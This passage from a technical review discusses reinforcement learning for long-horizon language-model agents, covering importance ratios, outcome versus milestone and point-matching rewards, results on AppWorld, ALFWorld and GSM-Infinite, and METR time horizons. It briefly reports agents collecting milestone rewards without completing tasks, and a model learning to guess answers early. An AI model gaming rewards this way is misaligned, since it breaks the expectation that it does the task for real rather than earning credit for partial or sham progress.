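The curriculum clearly worked best, but the theorem explains only part of the results in the table. According to the theory, mixing lengths should be about H times slower than the curriculum, because only one sample in H has the useful length. In the experiment, mixing left the model worse than it was before training. Training only on length 5 also failed, although successes weren't exponentially rare at that length. At the initial success rate of 3.6 per cent, a group of 16 attempts would contain a success about 44 per cent of the time if all problems were equally hard.

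The curriculum didn't follow the theorem's promotion rule. For a 50 per cent success rate at length five, each qⱼ would have to reach about 0.87, but dividing the final accuracy at length two by that at length one gives only 0.68. The condition on the starting model held, since the same calculation for the untrained model gives values between 0.33 and 0.57 for steps two to five.

On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the curriculum model still beat the original model at Pass@128. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent after ordinary training on single GSM8K problems. With half as many length-four chains and more short ones, the model reached about the same accuracy at every length but used 24 per cent more training tokens.

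### The environment drops out of the ratio

When a model acts in an environment, part of the transcript comes from somewhere else. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, write the probability of a trajectory as

P_π(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where aₜ is the agent's action, sₜ is the state before it, and p describes the environment. The reference policy faces the same environment, so all factors of p cancel in the ratio:

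P_π(τ) / P_π₀(τ) = ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ].

An action usually consists of many tokens, so each factor is a product of token-level ratios. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens in each of 40 turns and reads 900 tokens of output after each turn. The transcript has 40,000 tokens, but only the 4,000 that the agent wrote contribute a ratio. If every ratio is 1.01, their product is about 10^17, whereas 40,000 such ratios would give about 10^173.

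Training software has to explicitly exclude the environment's tokens from the importance weight. A language model also assigns probabilities to a tool's output, and these change during training even though the tool doesn't, so their ratios would not cancel and the weight would be wrong. The cancellation also holds when the environment is random, but the optimum's density ratio can then exceed the cap of exp(R/β), as Liu's examples showed.

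The product matters most directly when an agent imitates stored trajectories, because the agent then has to reproduce particular actions. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to operate a command line by copying a stronger model. They kept only the first part of each trajectory. The agent solved 24 benchmark tasks at least once in eight attempts when they kept 4,000 tokens, 25 with 8,000, 29 with 12,000 and 26 with 16,000.

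A two-stage method did better with long trajectories. It first trained on short prefixes, then added only the continuations to which the resulting model assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Dang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the growing variety of late-stage histories, not to density ratios. But their selection rule favours continuations that the student already covers well, so the result is at least consistent with a coverage explanation.

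### Shared states and missing resets

Agents often reach the same situation by different routes. Suppose an agent has to read ten files in any order. The reference policy picks the next unread file at random, and the target policy always uses one particular order. The ratio for the whole trajectory is 10!, or about 3.6 million. If the state records only which files the agent has read, the largest state-action ratio is 1,260. This reduction depends on the conditions for merging states in offline learning, which an agent violates if it remembers the order and acts on it.

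Resetting an agent to an earlier step is harder than resetting plain text, because the agent may have changed files, updated a database or sent an email, and restoring the text doesn't undo these actions. A developer can take snapshots of a simulated computer, or replay the old actions if the environment is deterministic. Neither works for a purchase on a live website or a conversation with a customer. Algorithms that retry single steps, such as MTSS, or delete earlier ones, such as VGB, therefore can't be applied directly when actions can't be undone.

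Even restarting from the beginning can take serious engineering. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the state of each attempt in a simulated environment and replaced faulty server processes. Before these fixes, undetected corruption in the environments had held similar training runs at a score of about 47. Comparable runs reached 73 to 74 afterwards.

### Outcome rewards on AppWorld

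Pu and colleagues used that environment, AppWorld, to argue that outcome rewards can suffice for long agent tasks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications with about 100 users. The agent writes Python code to complete a request, and hidden tests check the final state. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 90 tasks and gave a reward of 1 only if every test passed. The average trajectory had 10,979 response tokens over 42.5 turns. Any tool output among those tokens adds no factor to the density ratio, so the ratio had at most 10,979 factors on average.

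Because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, every advantage is zero if all of them succeed or all fail. For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the probability of a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.05, this probability, which Pu and colleagues call "signal coverage", is 34 per cent for 8 attempts and 81 per cent for 32. It depends on the same success rate as answer-level coverage, though it isn't a density ratio. When p is tiny, the formula is approximately n · p, so the group size has to be of order 1/p. A group of 32 is therefore too small to help when the success rate is one in a billion.

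With 32 attempts per task, the share of ordinary test tasks that the model completed rose from 22.8 to 79.5 per cent. Allowing more turns and tokens at test time raised it to 83.2 per cent. The method is simple but needs a lot of compute; the whole run used 259,200 trajectories and about 2,690 GPU-hours.

Reducing the group to 8 attempts lowered performance by 16.4 points. Pu and colleagues say that this doesn't isolate the effect of mixed groups, because the smaller run also trained on only a quarter of the trajectories. They didn't run a comparison with equal computation, which they list as the most important open check on their central claim. They also trained each variant only once.

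Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered the score by 6.0 points, which suggests those tasks were useful once the groups were large enough. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed changed the score by only 1.8 points, to 77.7. However, that reward gives partial credit at the end of a trajectory and doesn't show which step led to it.

The main run avoided importance weights by making one update per batch. A variant that split each batch into two updates lost 17.4 points. The logged KL divergence between the two policies averaged only 0.00016 per token, but this adds up to about 1.8 over 11,000 tokens. Pu and colleagues don't attribute the loss to this drift alone, because the variant also made twice as many updates, each on half as much data.

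### Rewards for milestones

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) viewed outcome rewards less favourably in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. Their main benchmark, ALFWorld, is a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object. During GRPO training, 39 to 47 per cent of attempts completed part of the task but failed, and received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing.

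Their method, BEACON, works as follows.

1. A program detects milestones from changes in the environment, for instance when the agent picks up the right object, and divides each trajectory at those points.
2. Every action in a segment that ends in a milestone receives a reward, which shrinks by 5 per cent for each step between the action and the milestone. Actions after the last milestone receive nothing.
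3. The method compares each action's reward with the average for attempts that reached the same milestone.
4. It adds this local advantage to GRPO's ordinary advantage for the whole trajectory.

Suppose a task has five milestones, and an agent that has reached one has a 0.3 probability of reaching the next, with the same probability for the first. Only about 2 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a complete success, but 94 per cent contain an attempt that reaches the first milestone. If each milestone is rewarded, the signal about an action has to span only the steps to the next milestone, as with intermediate checks on a reasoning trace.

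The local comparison assumes that what happens after a milestone depends little on how the agent got there. An earlier method, GiGPO, instead compares actions that different attempts took in exactly the same state. Wang and colleagues argue that such repeated states become rarer as tasks get longer and policies improve, which also limits how much an agent can gain from merging states.

The next table gives success rates in per cent for two Qwen2.5 models. The starting rates come from prompting the models directly.

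| Model and task length | Start | GRPO | BEACON | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, short | 5.8 | 76.7 | 96.8 | 20.1 |
| 1.5B, medium | 5.1 | 73.9 | 87.0 | 13.1 |
| 1.5B, long | 0.0 | 53.5 | 92.9 | 39.4 |
| 7B, short | 30.2 | 84.1 | 95.1 | 11.0 |
| 7B, medium | 10.3 | 79.7 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| 7B, long | 3.2 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 25.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage of milestones grows with task length. The 7B results fit this, but for the smaller model the gain is lowest at medium length. The results for long tasks are also identical to those for one task type, in which the agent has to find two objects, so the effect of length cannot be separated from the effect of task type. Each evaluation used 128 samples across six task types, and all experiments used a single random seed.

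An agent can also earn rewards for milestones without finishing the task. For this reason, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4 per cent when Wang and colleagues removed the advantage for the whole trajectory. The same change did much less harm on the shopping benchmark WebShop, where milestones are closer to the final goal. Success there was 67.9 per cent, compared with 75.6 for the full method and 56.8 for GRPO.

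### Matching points in a reference solution

Maths problems have no visible milestones, such as picking up an object, so Fu and colleagues take milestones from one reference solution per problem. A language model extracts the solution's important intermediate results, or *reasoning points*. During training, another model judges how many of these points the policy's response has reached by the end of each segment. The segment's reward is the increase in that number, so the rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end of the response.

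A correct response may skip some of the points, because problems often have more than one solution. Fu and colleagues therefore give full credit for all points once the response reaches the answer. If some policy can reach the answer every time, the best policies are exactly those that do so, as under an outcome reward. If no policy can, the two rewards may rank policies differently. For a problem with ten points, a policy that always reaches eight points but never the answer earns 8, while a policy that reaches the answer half of the time and two points otherwise earns 6 on average.

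Imitation has to make the exact wording of the reference solution likely, whereas point matching rewards any wording that reaches the same results. Point matching therefore requires the policy to have some chance of reaching the next result, not of producing a particular text. In an experiment on harder maths problems, fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 51.0 to 9.8 per cent, while accuracy after point matching was 53.5 per cent.

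Fu and colleagues also compare the gradients theoretically. Suppose a problem has m points and the policy reaches each with probability p once it has the prerequisites. With an outcome reward, the number of trajectories needed for a useful update grows like p^−m, which agrees with the analysis of Motwani and colleagues. If every token is rewarded with the fraction of points that the whole response reached, the number grows like m. With separate rewards for each turn, it grows at most like (log m)². The last two results require that correlations between points aren't too strong. In a strictly sequential problem, the useful signal mainly concerns the early steps until the policy has learned them, because few attempts get further.

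On GSM-Infinite, a set of synthetic maths problems with adjustable length, an outcome reward was slightly better than segment rewards for short problems but much worse for longer ones. Fu and colleagues also trained on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 attempts with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Point matching beat the best alternative, which started the model from part of the reference solution. Training with a limit of 4,000 tokens worked better than training with a limit of 8,000 when the test allowed 16,000. With the 8,000-token limit, the model learned to guess an answer early. With the 4,000-token limit, it never succeeded during training, and all reward came from intermediate points. They have not tested the method on agentic coding.

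### How often the starting model succeeds

The studies' results seem to conflict on whether outcome rewards are enough, but their models started with very different success rates. The table compares training on outcomes alone with training that adds some form of partial credit.

| Task | Start | Outcome reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 22.8% | 79.5% | 77.7% (share of tests passed) |
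| ALFWorld, long, 7B | 3.2% | 64.7% | 90.0% (milestones) |
| ALFWorld, long, 1.5B | 0.0% | 53.5% | 92.9% (milestones) |
| GSM-Infinite, 8 steps | 13.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% (points) |
| GSM-Infinite, 16 steps | 5.6% | 8.4% | 41.5% (points) |
| GSM-Infinite, 24 steps | 5.6% | 9.1% | 19.1% (points) |

Partial credit helped a great deal when the starting model rarely succeeded, but made little difference or did slight harm when the model already solved more than one task in eight. So the results are mostly compatible, and none of them shows that outcome rewards work when the starting model almost never succeeds on any related task.

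The average starting success rate doesn't fully explain how much training helps. GRPO took the 1.5B model from 0 to 53.5 per cent on long ALFWorld tasks, yet outcome training barely helped on GSM-Infinite, where the starting rate was 5.6 per cent. One likely reason is that ALFWorld training also included easier one-object tasks, which may have served as an unplanned curriculum. On GSM-Infinite, the identical rates at 16 and 24 steps suggest that some early successes were lucky guesses, which would teach the model little. Prompting also matters, since asking the 7B model to reason before each action had already raised its success rate on long ALFWorld tasks from 3.2 to 17.6 per cent.

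### Task length in human hours

The tasks that agents can complete are getting longer. The evaluation organisation METR tracks this with a *time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Researchers record how long human experts take for each task and estimate how a model's success rate depends on that time, as foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the results in November 2026 with tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

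If failures were independent and irreversible, a ten-hour horizon would mean a 6.7 per cent risk of failure per hour of human work. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their errors need not be that rare. Progress is clearest where a program can check success. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

A time horizon doesn't measure coverage, because it is expressed in human hours, and a task that takes a person a day may require a few hundred tokens from an agent or a few million. It also describes the finished model, whereas coverage depends on how likely the model was to succeed before training. One base model might solve a task once in a thousand attempts and another once in a billion. Both would almost always fail METR's test, but only the first could realistically learn the task from outcome rewards on its own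 samples.
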